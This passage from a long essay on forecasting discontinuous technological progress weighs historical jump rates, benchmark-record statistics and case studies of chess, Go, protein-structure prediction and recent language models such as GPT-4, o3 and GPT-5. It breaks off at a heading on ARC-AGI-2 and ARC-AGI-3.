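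One possible explanation is that effort aimed at a metric smooths its progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, reasons that when many people work on a valuable problem, they divide it into subproblems. If the parts all depend on each other, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks, and if they can substitute for each other, total progress is a sum in which surprises partly cancel out. Suppose that 25 teams contribute equally to a measure and one of them makes ten years' progress in a single year. Total progress that year is (24 + 10) / 25, or 1.36 times the usual amount. This puts the overall measure only about four months ahead of schedule, although the team itself is nine years ahead.

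Some of the ten events fit this explanation. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Few people were trying to maximise the weight of ships or the altitude of shells, so a single builder could go far beyond the record by sacrificing more useful qualities.

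The transatlantic flight of 1919 fits less well, because shipping lines had been competing for the fastest crossing for decades. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without landing. The record then rose about fourfold. Nuclear weapons also fit badly, since they came from a concentrated effort that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A sudden increase in effort may break a trend that steady effort would keep smooth. AI Impacts did not measure the money or people behind each metric, so its table can't show whether this is right, and Grace lists the effect of effort among the open questions.

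DeepMind uses the AI Impacts count to support its assumption that general AI capabilities will improve without large jumps. However, DeepMind assumes smooth progress relative to computing power, research effort and data, whereas AI Impacts measured progress over time. If a company suddenly spent a hundred times as much on training, performance could jump above its trend over time while keeping the same relation to spending.

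Incentives can also make published progress look smoother without making the underlying advances smaller. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt argues that researchers often stop improving a system once it beats the record. His example is batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises the training of neural networks. Removing it would badly harm later image classifiers, but the work that introduced it lowered the record error on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%. If Greenblatt is right, progress might be less smooth where developers have reason to push a new technique as far as it will go.

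### Turning the counts into probabilities

AI Impacts gives rates for large robust jumps both per year and per data point. On average, a trend had 0.001 of them a year, and 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps. If every year or record has the same independent chance r, the chance of at least one jump in n of them is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The yearly rate of 0.1% gives about a 1% chance of at least one jump in ten years (1 − 0.999¹⁰). If a benchmark will see twenty new records in that time, the rate of 1.4% per data point gives about a 25% chance (1 − 0.986²⁰).

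These answers are far apart because the historical trends had few data points. Dividing 1.4% by 0.1% implies roughly one point every 14 years (AI Impacts averaged each rate across trends, so this is only a rough guide). In a trend like that, the two rates give similar forecasts. A field that sets two records a year has 28 times as many data points per year, so the forecasts differ by a factor of about 28.

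For such a field, records are in principle the better unit, because each one is a new opportunity for a jump and the amount of research varies from year to year. But the 1.4% rate comes from sparse records, and applying it to dense ones overstates the risk. If one historian notes the best performance once a year and another notes it every month, both will find the same jumps, but the second may have twelve times as many data points and so a twelfth of the rate per point.

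The jump needed to meet the century threshold also depends on how fast a measure usually improves. A hundred years of progress is a 2.7-fold gain for a measure that grows by 1% a year, but a gain of about 10³⁰-fold for one that doubles every year, which hardly any technology could deliver at once. A forecaster working on AI therefore needs a rate of jumps per record from a field where records are set about as often, with jumps defined relative to the usual improvement between records. Even without such a rate, 25% is much too high for a jump of a hundred years' progress in a single AI benchmark.

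The yearly rate implies a 39% chance that someone watching 50 independent benchmark trends would see at least one large robust jump in ten years.

Large robust jumps supplied about 14% of all the progress in an average trend, so a performance level picked at random along the trend had about a 14% chance of falling inside one. Jumps can make up this much of the progress despite being rare because each one is so large. For the planner in the earlier example, who is preparing for a machine that becomes dangerous at a particular score, 14% is closer to the relevant number than 1%, though it too comes from trends that AI Impacts chose because they seemed likely to contain jumps.

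### Sempere's estimate and the objections to both counts

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, which was not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had been sudden. He decided that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

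To compare this with AI Impacts' stricter definition, Sempere assumed that a third of his big jumps would count as large and robust, or about 4 of the 50. This assumption can be partly checked against eight of his technologies that AI Impacts had investigated. He considered nearly all eight plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts found large robust jumps in three. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to three quarters. Even if the classification is right, a sample of 50 is compatible with a rate anywhere between roughly 3% and 19%.

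Sempere also estimated timing. Technologies with a big jump took an average of 88 years to have one, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later, and excluding printing. This gives a yearly rate of a little over 1%. Multiplying that by a one-in-ten chance that a technology ever has a large robust jump gives about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Sempere's one-third adjustment is nearly the same as the 32% of trends in which AI Impacts found such jumps. For AI, he raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large robust jump at some point, at about 2% a year if it happens, but said he had not reached these numbers in a principled way.

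Selection affects both counts, because AI Impacts looked for jumps and Wikipedia's editors may have favoured inventions that changed things suddenly, which make better history. The breadth of the categories could also matter, since a broad one such as robotics has many more chances for a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. But when Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow technologies, 24% of each group had a big jump.

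Sparse data can create false jumps or hide real ones. AI Impacts sampled book production only once or twice a century, so points a hundred years ahead of the trend were unremarkable, and its count includes no robust jump from the printing press. Sempere considers this omission a fault in the method. He could include technologies without good numbers, but only by relying on his own judgement, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many.

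The objection about metrics is harder to answer. Someone looking for either smooth progress or a jump can usually find a measure that shows it. Nuclear weapons and the telegraph, for example, each jumped on some measures and progressed smoothly on others. A forecaster can limit the problem by choosing a metric for its practical importance before looking at the data, but counting jumps across arbitrary metrics doesn't give the probability that an important one will jump.

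### A power law for records

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, avoided hand-picked cases by modelling every improvement in a large set of records. Speedrunners try to finish a video game in the shortest possible time, and a public website keeps their records. Erdil and Sevilla used 1,731 world records in 25 categories, along with 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021. Their model is

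ln(size of improvement t) = α + β × ln(t) + error

Here t is 1 for the first improvement, 2 for the second, and so on. For machine learning, size means the gain in log-odds. α sets the typical size of the first improvement, and β determines how quickly improvements shrink. In speedrunning β was about −0.93, so the tenth improvement was typically 12% as large as the first. In machine learning it was about −0.57, so the tenth was typically 27% as large. Most benchmarks have too few records to estimate α and β well on their own, so the model estimates them partly from the other benchmarks.

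To test the model, Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden one. The average error was 10.6%, against 16.9% for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast was easy to beat because every hidden result was an improvement. A version of the model in which improvements shrink exponentially had an average error of 10.8%, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right. The speedrunning test was harder in one respect, because they forecast the record eight weeks ahead and it might not have changed by then. Their forecasts still did better than assuming no change.

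The model's error term has a standard deviation of about 1 on a logarithmic scale, so 95% of improvements should fall between roughly a seventh of the typical size and seven times it. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that improvements ten times the recent size should happen at most about once in fifty records. The actual errors matched the model, with about 2% off by a factor of more than seven. Large sudden improvements are therefore unlikely on any one occasion, but the model doesn't rule them out.

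A per-record rate like this is useful in a field where records are set often. If one record in fifty is a step ten times the usual size, twenty records have a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of including at least one. Such a step would usually be much smaller than the jumps AI Impacts was looking for. If a benchmark has two records a year and each normally adds the same amount, a step ten times as large is equal to five years of progress. It comes half a year after the last record, so it is 4.5 years early.

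The model leaves out changes of pace. Some speedrunning records improved slowly for a long time and then rapidly, but there were too few of these shifts for Erdil and Sevilla to model. The benchmark data also end a year before ChatGPT's release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws the same cautious conclusion from statistical work on benchmark records, and adds that the evidence is very limited.

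### Other counts of AI benchmark records

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used an algorithm to group 1,079 record curves by shape. The curves came from 654 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, and each had at least five records over at least a year. The algorithm found three groups: 460 curves (43%) rose steadily, 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off, and 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat before a burst of progress.

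The 22% is not a jump rate, because the algorithm grouped curves by shape without calculating how many years early each burst came. A curve can also stay flat because nobody is working on the benchmark, and the first modern system tried on it may then add several years of progress made elsewhere all at once. But the 22% does mean that a flat record is poor evidence that a task will stay hard.

Short records limit any count of this kind. Ott and colleagues found results from three or more dates for only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks they collected. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated.

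Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, counted many more cases, covering 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. The tasks include 385 in AI, 33 families of superconductors, data-science competitions and Formula 1 circuits. They measured waiting times in attempts rather than years. In all nine datasets, records came in bursts separated by long periods without any, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the wait for the next one tended to be.

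This pattern is a problem for the formula above, which treats records as independent. The number of records in the next ten years is also hard to predict. If a benchmark is equally likely to have 5 records or 35, rather than certain to have 20, then at 1.4% per record the chance of a large robust jump is 7% in a slow decade and 39% in a busy one. The average is 23%, close to the original 25%, but a forecaster who notices early that records are coming quickly should move toward 39%.

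Yin and Wang's results are also evidence against a simple model in which each attempt is a random draw from a fixed range of quality. Under that model, if one attempt in ten would beat the current record, beating it takes ten attempts on average. Only about one attempt in twenty would then beat the new record, so the next takes about twenty. As a result, ten times as many attempts yield only about 2.3 extra records. Yin and Wang found that records accumulate faster than this, though more slowly than attempts do. They attribute this to occasional radical changes that make many small refinements possible.

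In a series of programming contests, contestants set about 2.3 times as many records in phases when everyone could see the leading solution as in phases when solutions stayed hidden. If AI companies publish less, outsiders may see fewer and larger steps even when progress inside the companies is as steady as before. Yin and Wang counted how often records fell but didn't measure how many years early each one came, so the bursts they found may contain no jumps in the sense used here.

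### How unevenly research advances are distributed

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records the economist's view that most innovation consists of many small improvements, with a few bigger ones, and that progress measured by citations is not lumpy in any academic field. If a few discoveries did account for most of the progress in a field, one team could get far ahead by making one of them.

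Hanson's evidence is that citations are distributed in nearly the same way in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. A few papers get many times the average. Hanson argued that if advances in AI were unusually lumpy, citations to AI papers should be too. He also compared a single impressive system to a single large earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

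Citations may be a poor measure of the size of an advance. Hanson himself suggested that they might reflect a paper's rank within its field, in which case every field would show the same distribution however lumpy its progress was. Citations also miss the work that companies keep secret, which includes some of their best.

Progress looks less even when measured more directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each new technique reduced the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. They put the total gain in efficiency by 2023 at 3,360-fold, with two changes accounting for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The larger was a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language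 models. The other was a 3.7-fold gain from dividing computing power better between model size and training data. Most of the other techniques they tested contributed less than a factor of two each. These totals are extrapolations, since the largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters.

Even so, the transformer's advantage arrived gradually, because it grows with scale. In one set of experiments, transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Developers were increasing their training compute about fourfold a year, so they gained the benefit of one large discovery over several years. A field can therefore depend on a few big ideas, as Hanson's opponents believe, and still produce fairly smooth performance records.

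## Sudden gains in games and protein structure

The AI Impacts collection included chess but not Go or protein structure, two of the best-known examples of sudden progress in AI. Chess is the easiest of the three to measure because one organisation has rated chess programs since the 1980s.

### Chess

Chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two ratings:

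expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is a player's lead in rating points. A player who leads by 200 should score about 76% of the available game points. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the top rating on the association's list rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007, with little variation. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers 1984 to 2018 and reports no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

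The most notable jump, worth four years of progress, came in 2008, when the association moved to faster computers and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The faster computers raised the average program's rating by 120 points. The Swedish list alone is not enough to separate the two causes, but two other rating lists also jumped at about that time without changing their hardware, so the new program accounts for part of the gain.

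For the public, the important event was world champion Garry Kasparov's 3½–2½ loss to IBM's Deep Blue in May 1997. He had beaten the machine 4–2 in February 1996 (Internet Chess Club, 2025), and IBM had then upgraded it heavily. A match result is a threshold score, so it can change quickly while the machine's rating climbs slowly. Suppose a machine gains 50 rating points a year and goes from 150 points behind the champion to 150 ahead in six years. Its expected score in a single game rises from 30% to 70%, but if no game is drawn, its chance of winning at least four games out of six rises from 7% to 75%.

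Deep Blue also ran on specialised chips, so it was well ahead of the programs on the Swedish list. The best of those passed the highest human rating only in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 against Kasparov's 2,851, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). If the top rating on the list rose by 50 points a year, it would have been near 2,450 in 1997, about 400 points below Kasparov's. If Deep Blue was roughly his equal, IBM's chips and engineers had put it about eight years ahead of the programs on the list. This estimate is rough because those programs and human players earn their ratings against different opponents, and one short match is weak evidence of who is stronger.

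At least two people anticipated Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion. Pascutto recalls in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go* that in 1989 Feng-hsiung Hsu, who went on to build Deep Blue, plotted the strength of existing chess computers against their speed and predicted what it would take to beat the champion. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, published an article predicting that a program would first win such a match in 1997. After Deep Blue's victory, chess programs kept improving at about the same rate. The top rating reached 3,558 in July 2020, a gain of 47 points a year since 2006, partly due to newer hardware.

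### Go before AlphaGo

The method that worked for chess failed for Go. A chess program searches through moves and replies, then scores the resulting positions, largely by counting pieces. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) explain in *Go-bot, Go* that a Go player can have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, and that programmers had no simple way to tell who was ahead. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors hardly improved Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. The best programs of the time played like an average amateur.

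Around 2006, programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search. From a given position, the program plays many random games to the end and counts how many it wins. If it wins 73% of the random games that follow one move and 54% of those that follow another, it ranks the first move higher. It then runs more simulations on the promising moves, so its search tree grows deepest there. The method removed the need for a scoring rule, and extra computing power once again made programs stronger.

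Go players measure amateur strength in dan grades. One grade is worth roughly one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game. Zen, a leading program, rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on the online server KGS, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). Grace's data from several sources also show a gain of about one grade a year.

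Then progress slowed. In 2012 Zen beat a 9-dan professional, the highest professional rank, with a handicap of four stones. Crazy Stone, another leading program, did the same in 2013 and 2014. Martin Müller's blog (2015) records that Zen was still taking four stones against professionals in September 2015. On KGS, programs reached 6 dan in March 2012, though a reply to yoyoma's post *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) said that the fast time limits made the programs look stronger than they were. No program reached 7 dan until January 2016, when an experimental version of Zen briefly held that grade. The professional player O Meien (2013) wrote in a Japanese computing magazine that programs had gained nearly a stone a year for almost a decade but had come no closer to the top players in the past year. He could not tell whether the current direction would ever lead to an even game.

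### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, without a handicap and won all five formal games. Silver and Hassabis (2016) reported in *AlphaGo* that it had also won all but one of 500 games against other programs. The program combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and one to estimate who was winning. The second network provided a way to score Go positions, which earlier programs had lacked.

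DeepMind later rated its versions of AlphaGo on one scale. The figure for Crazy Stone below is an approximate reading from a chart in DeepMind (2017). The other figures come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017).

| Program | Elo rating | Result | Hardware used for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | about 1,900 | Beat 9-dan professionals with four stones | – |
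| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | 176 graphics processors |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | 48 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4 of Google's AI chips |
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, October 2017 | 4 of Google's AI chips |

AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves, while earlier versions had also studied human games. After three days of training, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, close to the 87 wins in 100 predicted by its 327-point lead in Elo rating.

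The size of the jump depends on how a forecaster treats the slowdown. In 2012 the best programs were about four stones behind a strong professional. At the earlier rate of a stone a year, they would have drawn level in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo arrived on trend. At the slower rate observed from 2012 to January 2016, about one grade in just under four years, closing the gap would have taken about 15 years, until 2027, which makes AlphaGo about 11 years early. Both estimates are rough, partly because the professionals who gave those handicaps were past their best and weaker than Lee.

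In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the Lee match, Brundage (2016) argued for a return to trend. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, whereas individuals, pairs or small university groups had written most earlier programs. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, while Brundage found no other program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. The smallest version that DeepMind tested had 48 processors and one graphics processor, and was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo might have been a few years ahead of schedule, but that forecasters should compare a program with others built with similar resources.

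Extra hardware would not have done as much for the older programs. Grace's data suggest that doubling the computing power of a Go program added about 100 Elo points, and less at higher levels. Going from 36 processors to the roughly 1,200 that AlphaGo used against Fan Hui is about five doublings, which would have added at most 500 points. AlphaGo Fan was more than 1,200 points ahead of Crazy Stone. In DeepMind's tests, more hardware took AlphaGo from about 2,200 points to well over 3,000. The comparison leaves out the graphics processors, but it suggests that the neural networks mattered largely because they let the program make good use of a big cluster.

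The later versions of AlphaGo are harder to explain as a return to trend. A field that is only catching up should slow down once it reaches the trend, yet AlphaGo gained about 1,450 points in the 19 months after the Lee match while using a twelfth as many chips during play. Silver and colleagues found that a newer network design added over 600 points, and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. The first AlphaGo may have been mostly a return to trend, but the whole sequence looks more like a faster rate of progress that began with neural networks.

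In July 2017, 16 months after the Lee match, two other programs, Zen and Taiwan's CGI, each beat the 9-dan professional Chou Chun-hsun 2–0 in even games, according to the computer-go.info list of results. By 2018, people could run a professional-level opponent on a personal computer.

### Who forecast the result in Go

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who writes the Go program Aya, extended the trend in program strength and found that machines would overtake the best humans in four years. According to Brundage, he was one year off. Most of the better-known predictions were later:

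| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast for a machine at or above the top human level |
|---|---|---|
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, builder of Deep Blue | 2007 | Within about 10 years |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, author of Aya | 2011 | 2015 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | Maybe 10 years |
| Michael Bowling, builder of a leading poker program | early 2015 | At most 5 years |
| David Levy, chess master | repeated until 2016 | About 2035 |

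Yamashita's success is good evidence for extending trends, but it is a single forecast and he was somewhat lucky. If he had made the forecast in 2014, after progress had slowed, he would probably have predicted a later date and been further off. The slowdown turned out to be temporary, but nothing in the ratings showed this at the time.

In HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*, Levy explained that he expected programmers to have great trouble turning Go knowledge into code because strong players often cannot explain why one position is better than another. This was a sensible inside-view argument, but it assumed that programmers would have to write the knowledge down, whereas AlphaGo learned it from examples. In *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu was close to the right date but wrongly expected programs to succeed through the kind of intensive search that Deep Blue had used.

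The leap surprised some specialists. David Fotland, who had written Go programs for decades, told Scientific American that it was "completely unexpected and unprecedented". But Brundage knew of no careful survey of what experts had expected, so people may remember the pessimists mainly because they were wrong.

### A check on cherry-picking: Go on a small board

People remember AlphaGo because it was a surprise, so it is a biased sample of how neural networks improved game-playing programs. Go on a 9-by-9 board is a useful comparison because the rules are nearly the same and many of the same programs play on both board sizes.

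On the small board, Monte Carlo tree search had already made the best programs about as good as the best people by 2014. Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat Chou Chun-hsun in an even small-board game in 2009, eight years before he lost to Zen and CGI on the full board. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) charts the highest ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. It shows a big jump on the full board in 2016, when deep learning arrived, but Yamashita noted that improving on the small board seemed very hard.

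The chart somewhat exaggerates the full-board jump because the server was closed from 2012 to 2015, so several years of progress appear at once. The small-board record has the same gap but no comparable jump. Strength on the small board may have been close to a limit, or random games may already have been good enough for evaluating its shorter games. Either way, one new method produced a large gain in one game and a small gain in its closest relative. Machines often reach professional level without a famous leap, as they did in shogi (Japanese chess). In spring 2015, a poster by the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2015) described shogi programs as already level with professionals and Go programs as only 5- or 6-dan amateurs.

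### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long tried to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. The organisers hand out sequences whose structures laboratories have found but not yet published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the real structures. Because nobody can train on the answers, CASP avoids much of the contamination that affects other AI benchmarks.

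The main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers a score of about 90 comparable with laboratory results.

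The hardest category contains proteins with no known relative that could serve as a template. The table gives approximate median scores for the best team in that category.

| Round | Best team's median GDT |
|---|---|
| 2006 to 2014 | between 30 and 45, with no clear trend |
| 2016 | about 40 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | just under 60 |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 |

Across all the proteins in the 2020 round, including the easier ones, AlphaFold 2 had a median of 92.4.

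The flat decade makes the years-early formula almost useless, because any gain counts as a huge jump when the past rate is near zero. A better baseline comes from the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who judged that progress had resumed in the two rounds before 2018 and that AlphaFold then delivered about two rounds' worth of improvement in one. By that estimate, the 2018 result was about two years early, and an ordinary round was worth about 10 points, or 5 a year. At that rate, the further gain of about 27 points in 2020 would have taken five and a half years instead of two, so AlphaFold 2 was about three and a half years early relative to AlphaFold. Each round uses different proteins, so a few harder or easier ones could shift these figures.

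The assessors had no doubt that the 2020 gain was exceptional. Moult said that, in some sense, the problem was solved, and the organisers' report on the round described an enormous jump in accuracy. Both were referring to single protein chains, and predicting how several proteins fit together, or how one changes shape as it works, remained much harder.

The gains in protein structure prediction came mainly from new methods and a strong team. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so biologists can find likely contacts by comparing related sequences. Academic groups had used neural networks to improve these predictions before 2018. The first AlphaFold predicted distances between amino acids rather than just whether they touched. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind replaced most of the system with a network that learned to predict a three-dimensional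 structure from the sequences. Training took a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors, a modest amount for a large AI company even then.

Few people expected accuracy near that of laboratory work by 2020, although the 2018 result was a strong hint. Assuming another gain of nearly 20 points would have given a forecast of just under 80, fairly close to the actual 87, while returning to the older trend would have given about 70. In 2021 DeepMind released the program's code, and David Baker's group at the University of Washington published a system that came close to its accuracy. By the 2022 round, most of the leading teams were building on AlphaFold 2.

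### Which causes were visible beforehand

Computing power was the easiest cause to foresee. Hsu could plot chess strength against speed eight years ahead because the method stayed the same. Go programmers also had curves relating strength to computing power. Before the Lee match, Brundage used DeepMind's curve to show that longer thinking time might bring AlphaGo up to Lee's level. Nobody outside DeepMind could have done this a year earlier, because the curves for older programs understated how well neural networks would play on a large cluster.

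The new methods gave some warning too, but only a short one, and it came from small experiments rather than from the records. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported that a neural network could beat GNU Go, an older program, in 86% of games without searching ahead, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Müller called such networks very promising for Go in the same month, ten months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. In protein structure, the neural networks of 2016 and the first AlphaFold preceded the sudden gain by two to four years. In both fields the new method suited the task unusually well. A network that finds patterns in images can also find them on a Go board, and biologists had already collected the sequences and structures that AlphaFold needed.

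Effort was the hardest factor to see. IBM challenged Kasparov in public, but DeepMind announced its win over Fan Hui three months after the match, and until then outsiders could not know how many people and processors it had committed. The trend in Go up to 2015 reflected what small teams could do with small budgets. A promising result from a new method is therefore a reason for forecasters to allow for a milestone arriving early, especially in a field where a rich company could suddenly outspend everyone else.

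## Sudden gains since large language models

AlphaGo could only play Go and AlphaFold could only predict protein structures, so each system's gains showed in a single task. A language model can attempt almost anything that people can put into words, so a new one may be far ahead on one test, throughout a field such as mathematics, or on an index that combines many tests. A gain on one test may come from training aimed at that test, but a gain on a broad index means that many abilities have improved earlier than expected at the same time.

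### GPT-4's long lead

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and no model surpassed it on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models between then and June 2026. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days, and the median lead was about seven weeks.

A lead measures how long competitors took to catch up, whereas the years-early formula compares a result with the trend before it. A new model that raises the record on the index by 6 points leads for a year if rivals gain 6 points a year, but for only six months if they gain 12. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two possible explanations for the long lead, that GPT-4 was an outlier at launch and that competition has become much fiercer since. Epoch AI's counting rule also shortens the later leads, because any model with a higher estimated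 score becomes the new leader, even if the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

GPT-4 was clearly ahead on Epoch AI's broad public index. Measuring how far it was ahead of the earlier trend would require data from before March 2023, but the index doesn't cover models from before that year, for which benchmark results are sparse and estimates are noisy.

### Reasoning models

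OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Earlier language models had learned mostly by predicting text, and they started answering immediately. For a reasoning model, developers add a long stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems whose answers software can check, and training adjusts its parameters to make the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. Before answering a new question, the model writes out its working at length, often trying several approaches and correcting mistakes. Developers can get better answers from the same model by letting it write more.

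The best-known evidence of a jump comes from ARC-AGI-1, the first of the grid-puzzle tests. GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's first reasoning models reached at most 32%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 made six attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper run, writing about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, and 1,024 attempts in the other. The cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560, while a person would do one for about $5.

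The size of this jump depends on which earlier systems a forecaster compares o3 with. OpenAI's ordinary language models, which had never held the record on ARC-AGI-1, had gained 5 points in four years, and at that rate the next 71 points would have taken more than 50 years. Competition entries built for the test had risen from about 20% to 53.5% over the same four years, and o3 was about 2.6 years ahead of their trend in either percentages or log-odds. Even 2.6 years may overstate the jump, since ARC Prize noted that a large combination of low-budget competition entries could by then score 81% on a similar set of private puzzles.

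François Chollet, who created the test, argued that o3 owed its score to a new method, because no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to that score. The two o3 runs give his argument some support. Multiplying the computing power by 172 added 0.8 to the log-odds of the score, while the step from GPT-4o to o3 had added 4.1. However, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the test's public practice puzzles. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the training.

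Mathematics showed a similar gain. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When the test appeared in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. A month later OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3. Epoch AI measured only about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, perhaps because OpenAI had used more computing power in its own test.

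The gain also appeared on the broad index. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7, against 129.3 for the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released a month earlier. GPT-4o was no longer the best model by then, so the best score rose by less than this difference. Part of the gain may not have come from reasoning, because GPT-4.1, which answers without long reasoning, reached 137.5 four months after o1. Reasoning models are still the clearest case since GPT-4 of a new method that raised scores on many kinds of task within months. Epoch AI's curve fits suggest that the index began to climb faster in 2024.

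### GPT-5 and the jump that did not come

After o3, some forecasters thought another large gain was likely in 2025, because companies were spending far more on reinforcement learning and bigger models. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher recalled finding the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by the time GPT-5 came out in August. METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about two and a quarter hours, a shortfall of about a year of progress at the historical rate of one doubling every 210 days.

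Time horizons grew faster in 2025 than before, doubling about every 135 days. The researcher noted that the data would also fit a single bump when o3 came out, followed by growth close to the usual rate. The extra growth between January and GPT-5's release equaled about four months of growth at the historical rate, so if it was all one jump, the jump was small.

GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The released version of o3 had scored 147.1 four months earlier, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. But when Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, it found improvements as dramatic as those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on the tests that people cared about at each time. GPT-5 seemed a small step largely because earlier releases had delivered most of the gain. OpenAI's models gained about 21 points on the index in under nine months, from the late-2024 version of GPT-4o to GPT-5.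 Of those points, o1 added 13, o3 another 4 and GPT-5 the last 3. If OpenAI had not released o1 and o3, outsiders would have seen the same progress as one large jump.

Expectations also affected how sudden the gains seemed. Wildeford recalled in *GPT-5* that o3's results were shocking in December 2024 because they were well beyond what people expected, and that its release months later was underwhelming by comparison. A reader of the Redwood post objected that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. If so, its scores understate what the company could do at the time, and the lack of a jump is weaker evidence that progress was steady.

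### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

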